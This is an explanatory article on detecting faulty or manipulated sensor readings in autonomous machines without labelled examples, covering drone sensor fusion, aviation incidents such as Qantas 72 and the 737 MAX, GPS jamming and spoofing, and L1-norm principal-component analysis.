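# Detecting faulty or manipulated sensor data in autonomous machines without labelled examples

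## Why autonomous machines need to check their own sensor data

An autonomous machine, such as a drone or a self-driving car, chooses its next action based on its sensor data, usually without a person checking the data first. A broken sensor or a forged signal can therefore directly cause a wrong movement. Conformity scoring is one way to catch bad data before that happens. A program compares each reading (one value from one sensor at one time) with the other data and scores how well it fits. The scoring is unsupervised if the program doesn't need labels marking past data as good or bad.

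### How a drone estimates its own motion

A small drone typically carries an accelerometer, a gyroscope that measures how fast the aircraft is turning, a receiver for GPS or a similar satellite system, and a barometer, whose pressure readings give height. Flight software combines their readings into one estimate of position, velocity and orientation, a process called sensor fusion. It usually does this with an extended Kalman filter, which repeatedly predicts the drone's motion, compares the prediction with a measurement and corrects the estimate.

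ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, from the documentation of an open-source autopilot, describes the cycle of an early version of the filter on which the current ones build. The prediction uses only the gyroscope and the accelerometer. The software adds up the turning rates to get the drone's orientation, uses that orientation to convert the accelerations into north, east and down components, and removes the effect of gravity. It then adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and the velocities to get position. Small errors add up too, so the prediction alone is good for only a few seconds. The filter also keeps a running estimate of how large its error may have grown.

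Then the satellite receiver reports a position. Suppose the filter has predicted that the drone is 100 metres north of its take-off point, and the receiver reports 104. The four-metre difference is called the "innovation". The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement, by an amount that depends on the ratio between the expected errors of the prediction and the measurement. If the prediction is very uncertain and the receiver is expected to be accurate, the estimate moves nearly the full four metres; in the opposite case it hardly moves. The filter also corrects its estimates of velocity, orientation and gyroscope calibration at the same time, even though the receiver didn't measure them, because errors in these quantities tend to be correlated with errors in position.

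Combining sensor readings makes the filter useful, but it also lets one bad reading affect how the drone flies. The control loops use the fused estimate to set the motor speeds. If a false satellite position shifts that estimate four metres too far east, the loops tilt the drone west, and it leaves the spot where it had been hovering correctly.

ArduPilot's filter rejects a measurement when the innovation exceeds a set multiple of the expected error, for example three standard deviations. A tighter limit excludes more bad measurements but also more good ones. According to ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)*, fusion makes the vehicle less susceptible to faults in a single sensor, but this protection has limits. PX4, another open-source autopilot, runs one filter by default. According to its documentation, this protects against lost data but not against data so inaccurate that the filter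 and the control loops cannot compensate. Operators can instead run several filters side by side, each on a different combination of sensors, and let the software pick the most consistent. If an operator switches on satellite input in mid-flight while the receiver is faulty, PX4's default mode resets the drone's estimated position to the false one, which the documentation describes as "potentially dangerous". At start-up, the software cannot detect faulty satellite data at all because it has no earlier estimate to compare with.

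The filter can also err by rejecting a true measurement. *UAV-SEAD* (Kabaoglu and Sariel, 2026), a collection of drone flight logs, includes a flight in which the thrust commands and the distance sensor both indicated a sudden change of height. The filter treated the change as an outlier and left its height estimate unchanged.

On 22 May 2021, NASA's helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight on Mars, navigating with an inertial unit (an accelerometer and gyroscope) and a downward-looking camera that took 30 images a second. For each image, the navigation software read the timestamp, predicted where rocks and ripples should appear, and used the mismatch to correct its estimate. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, about 54 seconds into the flight a glitch lost a single image, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. The software kept correcting for "phantom errors",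 and the helicopter swung back and forth with tilts of more than 20 degrees. It landed safely, about five metres from its target. The engineers had designed it to tolerate large errors, including timing errors, and to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent. Checking the images alone might have revealed nothing wrong, because the fault was that each image was paired with the wrong time.

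### Why labelled faults are scarce

Supervised training, in which a classifier learns from many readings that experts have labelled good or bad, often fails to produce a working fault detector because there is too little labelled data. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) explain why in *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey of the field. Experts have to label the data by hand, which is expensive. It is also harder to collect examples of every kind of abnormal behaviour than of normal behaviour, and in fields such as air traffic safety the abnormal cases are catastrophes, which are very rare.

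Real faults are hard to record on drones. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that it may take hundreds of flights to observe one natural anomaly, and that reproducing one on purpose can cause an accident. Most researchers have therefore created faults themselves by cutting propellers, spoofing sensors or triggering software failures. ALFA, the most commonly used drone dataset, contains 47 real flights lasting 79 minutes in total. RflyMAD is far larger, but 5,132 of its flights are simulated and only 497 are real. A classifier trained on such data learns to recognise the kinds of faults that researchers chose to create.

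Kabaoglu and Sariel collected logs from 1,396 real flights, a little over 52 hours in total, and injected no anomalies. Human experts marked about two and a half hours as anomalous, just under 5 per cent of the flying time. By subtraction, roughly a quarter of the flights contain at least one marked anomaly, which seems inconsistent with the remark about hundreds of flights. The share is probably this high because the logs cover the development of custom-built aircraft as well as their routine use. A mature fleet would probably have fewer anomalies.

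Labelling was hard even with the logs. Any sensor might be faulty, so the experts could not use one as a reference for judging the others. They had to judge whether the readings were physically plausible, for instance whether the drone's position could jump while its tilt stayed the same. Their labels mark regions of interest rather than the exact start and end of each anomaly. They could not classify another 141 flights that looked abnormal in some way.

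Deliberate manipulation makes detection harder. There are no labelled examples of a new kind of attack, and Chandola and colleagues point out that adversaries adapt to make their data look normal.

Labels are still useful where they exist. *AeroTSBoost* (2026) presents a supervised detector that classifies short windows of telemetry from real drone logs, using features such as drift and rate of change. The paper argues that unsupervised methods often learn to reconstruct or forecast the data, which doesn't necessarily make them good at finding the few events an operator cares about. That is a reasonable objection, and an operator with a decent archive of labelled faults should probably use it, although the archive won't include kinds of fault that haven't happened yet.

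### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

Normal-only training is a compromise between full labelling and none, and it causes a good deal of confusion. An engineer trains a detector only on data known to be normal, and the detector flags whatever departs from them. This requires no examples of faults, but somebody must vouch that the training data contain none. Strictly unsupervised scoring needs no such guarantee, so the data used to work out what is typical may already contain faults.

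Chandola and colleagues distinguish the two, calling normal-only training "semisupervised". *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, from the manual of the popular software library scikit-learn, makes the same distinction in different terms, using "novelty detection" when the training data are clean and "outlier detection" when they contain outliers. Many research papers blur this distinction. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, observe that methods described as unsupervised typically assume clean training data, and Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*. Kabaoglu and Sariel, for example, call neural networks that learn from normal flights "unsupervised".

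Suppose a drone's barometer was badly calibrated during all the flights that an engineer recorded as normal. A detector trained on those flights learns the offset as normal, and may well raise an alarm when a technician replaces the barometer with a good one. Masakuna and colleagues list calibration errors, telemetry glitches and deliberate poisoning among the ways training data become contaminated. Patra and Ben Taieb demonstrate the effect of contamination on a toy set of 100 points, with normal points in one cluster and anomalies in two others. A standard detector trained on all 100 points as if they were normal accepted every anomaly.

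Strictly unsupervised scoring assumes that good data far outnumber bad. Chandola and colleagues warn that when this assumption does not hold, the false alarm rate (the share of good readings that trigger an alarm) is high. The assumption looks safe across the whole UAV-SEAD collection, where anomalies occur in under 5 per cent of the flying time, but it may not hold within a single flight. If a sensor fails at take-off, all its readings from that flight are wrong, and a program that has only that flight's data has no good readings from that sensor for comparison.

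The boundary is also less sharp in practice than in the definitions. Engineers can run many normal-only methods on unlabelled data if the anomalies are few and the method is robust enough that they don't distort its model of normal data. Much of the mathematics of conformity scoring aims to provide that robustness.

### The ACE project

One such attempt is Autonomous Conformity Evaluation (ACE), a project at Florida Atlantic University that grew out of work by Dimitris Pados and colleagues. *Conformity evaluation of data samples by L1-norm principal-component analysis* (Liu and Pados, May 2018) described a procedure that scores how well each sample fits the bulk of a data set, uses the scores to refine its estimate of the bulk, and repeats. *Conformity evaluation and L1-norm principal-component analysis of tensor data* (Tountas, Pados and Medley) extended the idea to larger data tables. The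 "L1 norm" in both titles measures size by adding up absolute values instead of squares, so a few extreme readings distort the result less.

In October 2020 the university announced a three-year grant of $653,393 from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Galoustian (2020) reports in *FAU Awarded U.S. Air Force Office of Scientific Research Grant for AI* that the money was for curating the data sets that AI systems learn from and for screening the live data they act on after training. The university has since pursued the first aim with a method for removing mislabelled training examples, which Galoustian (2025) describes in *FAU’s CA-AI Makes AI Smarter by Cleaning Up Bad Data*.

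Florida Atlantic University's *ACE* page illustrates the second aim with a drone much like the one above, whose flight controller fuses sensor data with a Kalman filter and may make a wrong decision if some of the data are non-conforming. ACE's planned output is an "alert value" for every entry in the data, from 0 for highly conforming to 1 for highly non-conforming. (In the tensor paper by Tountas and colleagues, high scores instead mark data that fit.) The software would pass entries with high alert values to a human or machine analyst rather than simply delete them, because a reading that does not fit may be the first evidence of a failing part, interference or manipulation.

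On the same page, Florida Atlantic University makes a much broader claim, that data-quality assurance is "a necessary condition for operational assurance" of autonomous machines. Data-quality assurance here means justified confidence that the data are fit for the decisions that depend on them, and operational assurance means justified confidence that the machine will behave acceptably where people use it. If the claim is true, no one can have justified confidence that a machine will behave acceptably while the quality of its data remains in doubt. The university supports the claim only with the drone example. Ingenuity's flight is at least a reason to examine the claim closely, because a wide margin for error helped the helicopter stay in the air on badly timed images, and it landed safely after it had stopped using the camera.

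### Vectors, matrices, tensors and subspaces

ACE treats sensor data geometrically, as vectors. At any moment, the drone's accelerometer gives three numbers, one for each direction in space, and its gyroscope gives another three. The satellite receiver adds latitude, longitude and height, and the barometer adds a second height. These ten numbers, written in a fixed order, form a vector. A vector of all the readings taken at the same time is called a sample.

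A drone that records ten quantities ten times a second for 100 seconds produces a matrix, a table with ten rows, one for each quantity, and 1,000 columns, one for each moment. If five drones fly the same route, their five tables stack into a tensor, a block of 50,000 readings with three directions: quantity, time and drone. Tountas and colleagues call each direction a mode and the number of modes the order, so this tensor has order three. A slice is one of these tables, the full record of one drone. A fibre is a single line of numbers through the block, such as one drone's barometer readings over the whole flight. Keeping the data in a block preserves several comparisons at once. A barometer reading may look odd beside the same drone's satellite height, its own earlier values, or the barometers of the other four drones.

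A subspace is easiest to see with two of the ten quantities. On a plot of the barometer's height against the receiver's height, both measured from the take-off point, every sample lies close to a straight line through the origin if both instruments work, whether the drone is at 10 metres or at 100. That line is a subspace. If the barometer gives 10 metres and the receiver 40, a check on either reading alone would accept it, because both are ordinary heights. But the point lies about 21 metres from the line. This distance is the residual, the part of the sample that the general pattern does not explain.

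The same is true of all ten quantities together, except that the line may become a plane or a flat set of higher dimension. Tountas and colleagues note that large data sets often have this kind of simple structure. A drone's data has it because the ten quantities all describe one body moving through the air, so they cannot vary independently. The flatness is approximate, because some of the relations between tilt and acceleration are curved. A small residual is evidence only that the sensors agree. If the barometer and the receiver both read 30 metres too high, the sample would still lie on the line.

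## Faulty, manipulated and merely unusual readings

A large residual doesn't show what caused it. The barometer may have broken, someone may have forged the satellite signal, or the drone may have done something it had never done before. Each case calls for a different response, and ignoring the reading is the worst response in the last case.

### Fault, error and failure

ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines terms for the steps by which a defect leads to an accident. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a component or system to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the correct one. A failure is the loss of an intended behaviour caused by a fault.

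Suppose a drone's barometer has a cracked housing, which is a fault. While the drone hovers at 10 metres, air leaking through the crack makes the barometer read 14 metres, which is an error. The flight software brings the drone down until the barometer reads 10. The drone is now at 6 metres and no longer holds the height its operator set, which is a failure. Many faults never cause a failure. The crack might make no difference in still air, and a Kalman filter might reject the error. Conformity scoring can detect only the error, through the misfit it produces, so it misses a crack that hasn't yet changed a reading.

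A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can give bad readings in fog even when nothing is broken, because the droplets scatter its light. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a working system is not good enough for the conditions. The separation makes sense because the remedies differ. Better components and self-tests reduce the danger from faults, but a lidar in fog will pass its self-test, so the manufacturer has to add a sensor that works better in fog, such as radar, or keep the vehicle off foggy roads.

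*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" both for problems with the sensor and for outside conditions such as fog and ice, since both corrupt the sensor's output. A narrower meaning is more useful for deciding what to do about a bad reading. It limits faults to problems in the sensor itself or in its electronics, software or calibration, and counts fog and ice as interference.

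### Five origins of bad sensor data

Possenti and colleagues review the literature on problems with cameras, lidar and radar, and sort these problems by root cause. They also provide a toolkit of 94 software routines that insert artificial problems into recorded data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar.

| Origin | Example | Routines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | An ageing laser diode shortens a lidar's range | 26 |
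| Environmental | Radar echoes bounce off a wall and produce a "ghost" vehicle | 34 |
| Calibration | Vibration turns a lidar slightly on its mount | 9 |
| Software | A camera drops images or gives them the wrong time | 16 |
| Combined | A cracked lens lets in moisture, which condenses | 9 |

The boundaries between categories are not always sharp. Heat causes a hardware fault if it bends a sensor's housing, but a calibration fault if it gradually shifts the sensor's settings. The combined category, which the paper calls "synergistic", is more speculative than the others because the researchers derived its entries by pairing single faults from the other four categories.

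The toolkit works on Boreas, a collection of recordings from real drives. A user chooses a fault, one of up to four severity levels and the stretch of frames to alter. The software then labels every altered frame with the fault, its severity and the part of the sensor responsible. Some routines use a physical formula. The lidar fog routine multiplies the strength of each laser return by e<sup>−2σr</sup>, where r is the distance to the object and σ measures how much the fog weakens light per metre. The exponent includes a factor of two because the light travels out and back. The routine also deletes every return from beyond the visibility limit, 3.912/σ. With σ at 0.039 per metre, visibility is about 100 metres, and a return from an object 50 metres away keeps 2 per cent of its strength. Most of the other severity settings are rules of thumb.

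The paper illustrates faults with one altered frame per sensor type for each origin, and leaves benchmarking detectors to future work. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, the researchers chose the pattern with the largest visible effect out of 100 random ones. They have not calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors. The toolkit could supply labelled tests for a conformity score, but it does not yet show how many faults such a score would catch. Like the drone datasets with staged faults, it contains only problems its makers thought of.

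### What errors look like in a data stream

A scoring program receives only numbers, whatever caused the problem. Suppose a drone has been climbing steadily at one metre per second, and its barometer gives one reading per second. The table shows six seconds of correct readings and six ways they can go wrong. The drift is faster than usual so that it is visible in six readings.

| Error | Readings (metres) |
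|---|---|
| None | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| Spike | 10, 11, 42, 13, 14, 15 |
| Stuck value | 10, 11, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Constant bias | 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 |
| Slow drift | 10, 11.1, 12.2, 13.3, 14.4, 15.5 |
| Dropout | 10, 11, none, none, 14, 15 |
| Delay | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 |

The spike is the easiest to find, because it differs sharply from the readings on either side. The biased readings rise exactly as they should, so a program that compares each reading with the previous one finds nothing wrong.

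Some of these errors are indistinguishable for part of a flight. During a steady climb of one metre per second, a delay of two seconds looks the same as a constant bias of minus two metres. They can be told apart only when the drone levels off, because the delayed readings then catch up with the true height while the biased ones stay two metres too low. A stuck barometer is hard to notice while the drone hovers, because a working one would also give nearly constant readings.

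The same fault can also produce different errors in different sensors. When a sensor's driver software crashes in Possenti and colleagues' toolkit, the camera routine keeps repeating the last good image (a stuck value), while the lidar routine outputs no points (a dropout). The toolkit also simulates delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for cameras and lidar and up to two seconds for radar. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in two seconds, so an otherwise perfect radar image with that delay could put every parked car in the wrong place.

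### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

Whether a program detects an error depends on what it compares the reading with. Researchers commonly distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies. Alos and Dahrouj (2022) apply this distinction to drones in *Using MLSTM and Multioutput Convolutional LSTM Algorithms for Detecting Anomalous Patterns*.

A point anomaly is a single reading that stands out from all the other data. If a drone has never flown above 120 metres and its barometer suddenly gives an altitude of 4,000 metres, a program can flag the reading without any other information.

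A contextual anomaly is a value that would be normal in other circumstances. A height reading of 0 metres is normal while the drone is on the ground, but anomalous when the satellite receiver gives 60 metres. The program has to check the whole sample to detect the problem.

A collective anomaly is a series of readings that are wrong together even if each one looks acceptable alone. Suppose the drone descends from 60 metres to 50 in ten seconds while its barometer reads 60 every second. After one second the barometer and the receiver disagree by only a metre, which could easily be noise. Ten identical readings during a descent are much stronger evidence that something is wrong. A program that scores each sample separately may miss the problem for several seconds, until the gap between the two instruments is too large to pass as noise.

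Alos and Dahrouj describe these as three kinds of "sensor fault". "Anomaly" is the safer word, because the categories describe how data differ from other data, whether or not a sensor fault caused the difference.

### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose a drone is hovering and its satellite position moves six metres east in two seconds. There are at least four possible causes:

- **Fault:** the receiver's software has made a mistake.
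- **Interference:** the satellite signals have bounced off a building, which lengthens their path and shifts the calculated position.
- **Manipulation:** someone nearby is transmitting counterfeit satellite signals.
- **A true but rare event:** a violent gust has pushed the drone six metres east.

The position readings could be identical in all four cases, so no score computed from them alone can identify the cause. The accelerometer can help show whether the cause was the gust. To move six metres from rest in two seconds, the drone has to accelerate at about three metres per second squared, which the accelerometer would register. If it registers nothing unusual, the drone probably did not move, but the accelerometer cannot distinguish between the other three causes.

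Data from other machines can help narrow down the cause further. Counterfeit signals will usually affect every receiver within range, whereas a software mistake in one receiver affects only that drone. A reflection may affect one drone and not another 20 metres away, so it can look like a fault at first, but it should disappear once the drone moves.

Sensor data does not show whether a disturbance was intentional. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) guide *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) describes jamming as radio noise that drowns out satellite signals. It can come from military transmitters, small devices that people use to hide their location, or malfunctioning television stations, and a receiver loses the signal in much the same way in each case. Spoofing is the transmission of counterfeit signals. IATA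 calls both jamming and spoofing "interference", but spoofing is also manipulation because it makes the receiver calculate a false position.

The right response depends on the cause. A technician can replace a faulty receiver, but a jammer would disrupt the new one too. If the cause is manipulation, the operator should also distrust readings that look normal, since an attacker may have designed them to look that way. If the gust was real, the flight software needs the reading to bring the drone back.

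### An emergency stop, a drifting gyroscope and two iced sensors

Any method that treats unusual readings as suspect will have difficulty with true but rare events. Suppose a self-driving car normally brakes at no more than three metres per second squared, but brakes at nine when a child runs into the road. The accelerometer reading is extreme compared with the car's past, but it matches the wheel sensors, which show the car slowing from 20 to 11 metres per second within one second. A program that scores distance from past values will flag this sample, but one that scores distance from the line relating the two sensors will accept it, because the sample still lies close to that line.

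Comparing sensors doesn't always show that a true reading is true, though. If the wheels lock on a slippery road, the wheel sensors correctly give a speed of zero while the car slides on at 15 metres per second. Every sensor is working, but the usual relation between wheel speed and motion no longer holds, so the residual is large. On these readings alone, the skid looks like a broken wheel sensor. To tell them apart, the program needs another measurement of speed, for instance from the radar. It needs this quickly, because software that discards the unusual readings does so when the car most depends on them. The drone filter in the flight from the UAV-SEAD collection made this kind of mistake when it ignored a real change of height.

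A slowly drifting gyroscope poses the opposite problem, because every reading looks ordinary. Suppose the gyroscope's error grows by 0.0001 degrees per second every second. At 100 readings a second, the error changes by only a millionth of a degree per second between readings, which is far below the noise. After ten minutes the error is 0.06 degrees per second, but the drone's heading is wrong by 18 degrees if nothing has corrected it, because the errors add up. A reference built from the last minute of gyroscope data would drift along with the sensor. A compass is a better reference because it measures heading directly. Some drift is normal, and a Kalman filter like ArduPilot's continually corrects for it, so whether a drift counts as a fault depends partly on its size. Possenti and colleagues call gradual drift "particularly insidious" because the system keeps running while its sensors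 increasingly disagree.

Comparing sensors with each other can fail when ice covers several of them. Suppose a delivery vehicle has two forward-facing lidars, and freezing rain covers the windows of both. Neither registers anything more than 20 metres away, so their readings agree, and both miss a pedestrian at 35 metres. The vehicle's radar detects the pedestrian (assuming ice hasn't covered it too), but a score based on agreement with the majority would mark this one correct sensor as the least trustworthy. Possenti and colleagues point out that software for combining sensors often assumes they go wrong independently, but the weather can affect several at once. Comparing each lidar with its own recent readings works better here, since both lost their distant returns at about the time the rain began. That loss is only a clue, because a vehicle that turns to face a nearby wall also loses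 its distant returns.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched nose-down. This threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, and 12 of those injured were seriously hurt. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) summarises its three-year investigation.

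The aircraft had three units that measured its motion and the surrounding air. Two minutes before the dive, one of them began to send data with spikes in it. Many of the spikes occurred because the unit's processor labelled the value of one quantity as another. One of the affected quantities was the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which the flight control computers use to prevent a stall. The unit sent its false air data as valid, without a fault message.

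The computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings. When all three agreed, they used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed significantly from the other values, the computers instead used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike but could fail when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, because a new spike could arrive just as the stored value expired. The computers then used the false angle and pushed the nose down.

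A conformity check could have detected the spikes by comparing the unit with the other two, and the computers were already making that comparison. Their weakness was that they treated each spike as an isolated point anomaly, although the spikes had already continued for two minutes. A check that kept a running record for each unit could have excluded this one well before the dive. The unit had also flagged its own motion data as invalid, which was further evidence of a fault.

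The design flaw was also extremely hard to find in advance. According to the ATSB, this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which the flaw caused a dive, and the unit's failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation. Comparison with the other units showed which data were wrong, but after three years of work the investigators still could not establish what had triggered the spikes. They judged a software bug, a hardware fault and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, and lacked the evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

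### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but an automatic function called MCAS relied on only one at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor gave a high reading. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design.

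The US aviation regulator's review of both accidents (FAA, 2020) found that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS. The pilots could raise the nose with a switch, but each time they released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's replacement sensor, and no one had caught the mistake. Fortune (2018) reported that the captain's sensor on that flight gave an angle more than 20 degrees higher than the co-pilot's.

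This error was a bias rather than a spike, so earlier readings from the same flight would have been a poor reference, but the aircraft's other sensor was a good one. Boeing had designed a cockpit warning for disagreement between the two, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and, according to Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, stops MCAS from using them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A difference of 20 degrees would have been almost four times that limit.

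Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS, because the aircraft can fly without it and the software can switch it off. A function that the aircraft cannot do without needs another reference, such as an angle of attack calculated from other instruments. In calm air with the wings level, the angle of attack roughly equals the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of climb. An offset of 20 degrees should stand out clearly in a comparison with this value, which would also identify the bad sensor.

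### Interference with satellite navigation

Jamming and spoofing have become routine hazards for airliners. Based on data that aircraft record automatically, IATA's guide shows that GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. According to IATA's annual safety report (2026), reports of jamming rose by 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing rose by 193 per cent.

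The loss rate appears to have levelled off in 2025, but the problem may not have. A spoofed receiver may never lose its signal, so a count of signal losses can miss spoofing entirely. The number of crew reports is also an imperfect measure, since it may rise simply because crews have become more alert to incidents.

The disruption continued in 2026. Nick Careen, IATA's head of operations, safety and security, puts the increase in signal losses since 2023 at 60 per cent in his presentation *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reported that a GPS disruption affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby airspace on 9 November 2026.

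GPS jamming is easy to notice because the position disappears. Ruling out a broken receiver is harder, and IATA asks airlines to do this before they report interference to the authorities. The best reference is other aircraft. If dozens lose GPS over the same area at the same time, separate receiver faults are a very unlikely explanation.

A spoofed satellite receiver continues to give a position, sometimes without any cockpit warning, and a second receiver on the same aircraft may well decode the same counterfeit signals and give the same false position. IATA therefore recommends checking the position against sources that don't depend on satellites, such as radio beacons on the ground, the aircraft's inertial sensors and air traffic control. A sudden 50-kilometre jump in the satellite position is obvious when the inertial sensors register steady flight, but a gradual shift is much harder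 to detect.

Comparisons with other aircraft can also mislead after interference has ended. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner covers several hundred kilometres in that time, so it may be flying among aircraft with normal reception while its own receiver still has no usable position. Comparing it with those aircraft would wrongly suggest that its receiver is broken.

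## Measuring how well a sample fits the rest of the data

A program needs the subspace that describes good data before it can calculate residuals. Without labels, it has to estimate that subspace from the same data it is checking. Bad samples shift the estimate towards themselves, which shrinks their own residuals and enlarges those of the good samples.

L1-PCA keeps every sample and reduces the effect of the extreme ones on the fitted subspace. Another approach is to remove outliers before fitting, but *On the Rotational Invariant L1-Norm PCA* (2019) points out that outliers are hard to identify at that stage and that removing them often discards good samples by mistake.

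### Ordinary PCA and the effect of squaring

Suppose a drone has two altimeters, and an engineer writes each reading as a deviation in metres from that altimeter's long-run mean. In three samples, (2, 2), (3, 3) and (−2, −2), the altimeters agree, so the samples lie on a line at 45 degrees. In a fourth sample, (0, 6), one altimeter is wrong. The program has to find the line from the four pairs of numbers.

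Principal-component analysis (PCA) looks for the line through the origin along which the data spread out most. Write x<sub>i</sub> for sample number i and v for a direction, expressed as a vector of length one. The projection x<sub>i</sub>·v is the position of the sample's shadow on the line, measured from the origin. Ordinary PCA chooses the v that maximises the sum of squared projections:

Σ (x<sub>i</sub>·v)²

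By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of a sample equals its squared projection plus its squared residual. The lengths are fixed, so the line with the largest total squared projection also has the smallest total squared residual. Standard linear algebra finds this line exactly and quickly. If fitting the good data takes a plane or a larger subspace, PCA finds several perpendicular directions.

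The weakness comes from squaring, which lets a sample 6 metres from the origin contribute nine times as much to the sum as one 2 metres away. In the altimeter example, ordinary PCA puts the line at about 68 degrees, 23 degrees from the true one. It chooses this line because the sum is about 60, compared with 52 for the true line. The bad sample supplies just over half of that 60.

### Replacing squares with absolute values

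L1-PCA maximises the sum of the absolute projections instead:

Σ |x<sub>i</sub>·v|

The sample at 6 metres now counts at most three times as much as one at 2 metres. The line moves to about 62 degrees, and the bad sample's share of the total falls to 36 per cent. This is only slightly better than ordinary PCA. The method still doesn't choose the true line, which has a total of 14.1, compared with 14.8 for the line at 62 degrees.

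Tsagkarakis, Markopoulos and Pados (2017) report in *L1-norm Principal-Component Analysis of Complex Data* that the two methods give almost the same subspace on clean data. Without the bad sample, both would put the altimeter line at exactly 45 degrees. An engineer who chooses L1-PCA therefore loses little accuracy when the data are clean, and the main drawback is longer computing time.

For a subspace with r dimensions, Liu and Pados put the samples in the columns of a matrix X and the r directions in the columns of a matrix P. L1-PCA then maximises the sum of the absolute values of the entries in X<sup>T</sup>P. A program has to find all r directions together, because the best pair generally doesn't include the best single direction. In ordinary PCA, it can find the best direction, keep it, and add the next best.

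Both versions also depend on how the engineer prepares the data. A height in centimetres is a number a hundred times larger than the same height in metres, so it would dominate the fit. Kim and Klabjan (2017), in *L1-norm Kernel PCA*, assume that each quantity has mean zero and standard deviation one, which removes the units. But outliers distort means and standard deviations too. The three good altimeter samples have a mean of (1, 1), and adding the bad one moves it to (0.75, 2.25), so the example uses long-run means. Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, mention another option, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the samples.

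### Searching over plus and minus signs

Absolute values rule out the standard linear algebra, but they allow a different approach. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative. The sum of absolute projections is therefore the largest total a program can get by giving each sample a plus or a minus sign, adding up the signed samples, and projecting the result onto v. For any choice of signs, the best v points along the signed sum, and the total then equals the length of that sum. So L1-PCA with one component comes down to finding the signs that make the signed sum as long as possible:

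maximise ‖b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + b<sub>N</sub>x<sub>N</sub>‖, where every b<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1

In the altimeter example, the best signs are plus, plus, minus, plus. The signed sum is (7, 13), which has a length of 14.8 and points at 62 degrees. The next-best choice of signs gives a length of 9.5.

Four samples have 16 combinations of signs but give only eight different lines, because reversing every sign gives the same line. Each extra sample doubles both numbers. With two components, every sample needs two signs, so an exact search that skips duplicates still has to check about 134 million combinations for 15 samples and about 141 trillion for 25.

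*Some Options for L1-subspace Signal Processing* (Markopoulos, Karystinos and Pados, 2013) showed that the problem is NP-hard when both the number of samples and the number of quantities can grow, so there is probably no fast exact method for the general case. Kim and Klabjan showed that the sign search is equivalent to max-cut, the hard problem of splitting a network into two groups so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

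If the number of quantities is fixed, the number of steps in an exact search grows only polynomially with the number of samples N. For K components and data that span d dimensions, it grows as N<sup>dK − K + 1</sup>. This can still be impractical. For 1,000 samples of a drone's ten quantities, finding a single component takes on the order of 1,000<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, steps.

A practical program needs a shortcut, and *Efficient L1-Norm Principal-Component Analysis via Bit Flipping* (Markopoulos, Kundu and colleagues, 2016) describes one. The method starts with some set of signs and calculates how much reversing each sign on its own would change the squared length of the signed sum. It reverses the sign that increases the squared length most, then looks for the best reversal among the signs it hasn't yet reversed. When none of those would increase the squared length, it makes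 all the signs available again. It stops when no single reversal gives an improvement.

If the altimeter search starts with four plus signs, the signed sum is (3, 9), with a squared length of 90. Reversing the third sign raises the squared length to 218, while reversing any of the others lowers it. After that, reversing another sign doesn't raise it further, and the program has found the best line.

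For the drone's 1,000 samples, bit flipping takes on the order of ten million steps, ignoring constant factors. It can miss the optimum, because reversing two signs together may help when reversing either alone does not. Markopoulos, Kundu and colleagues often reached the exact optimum with it in their experiments.

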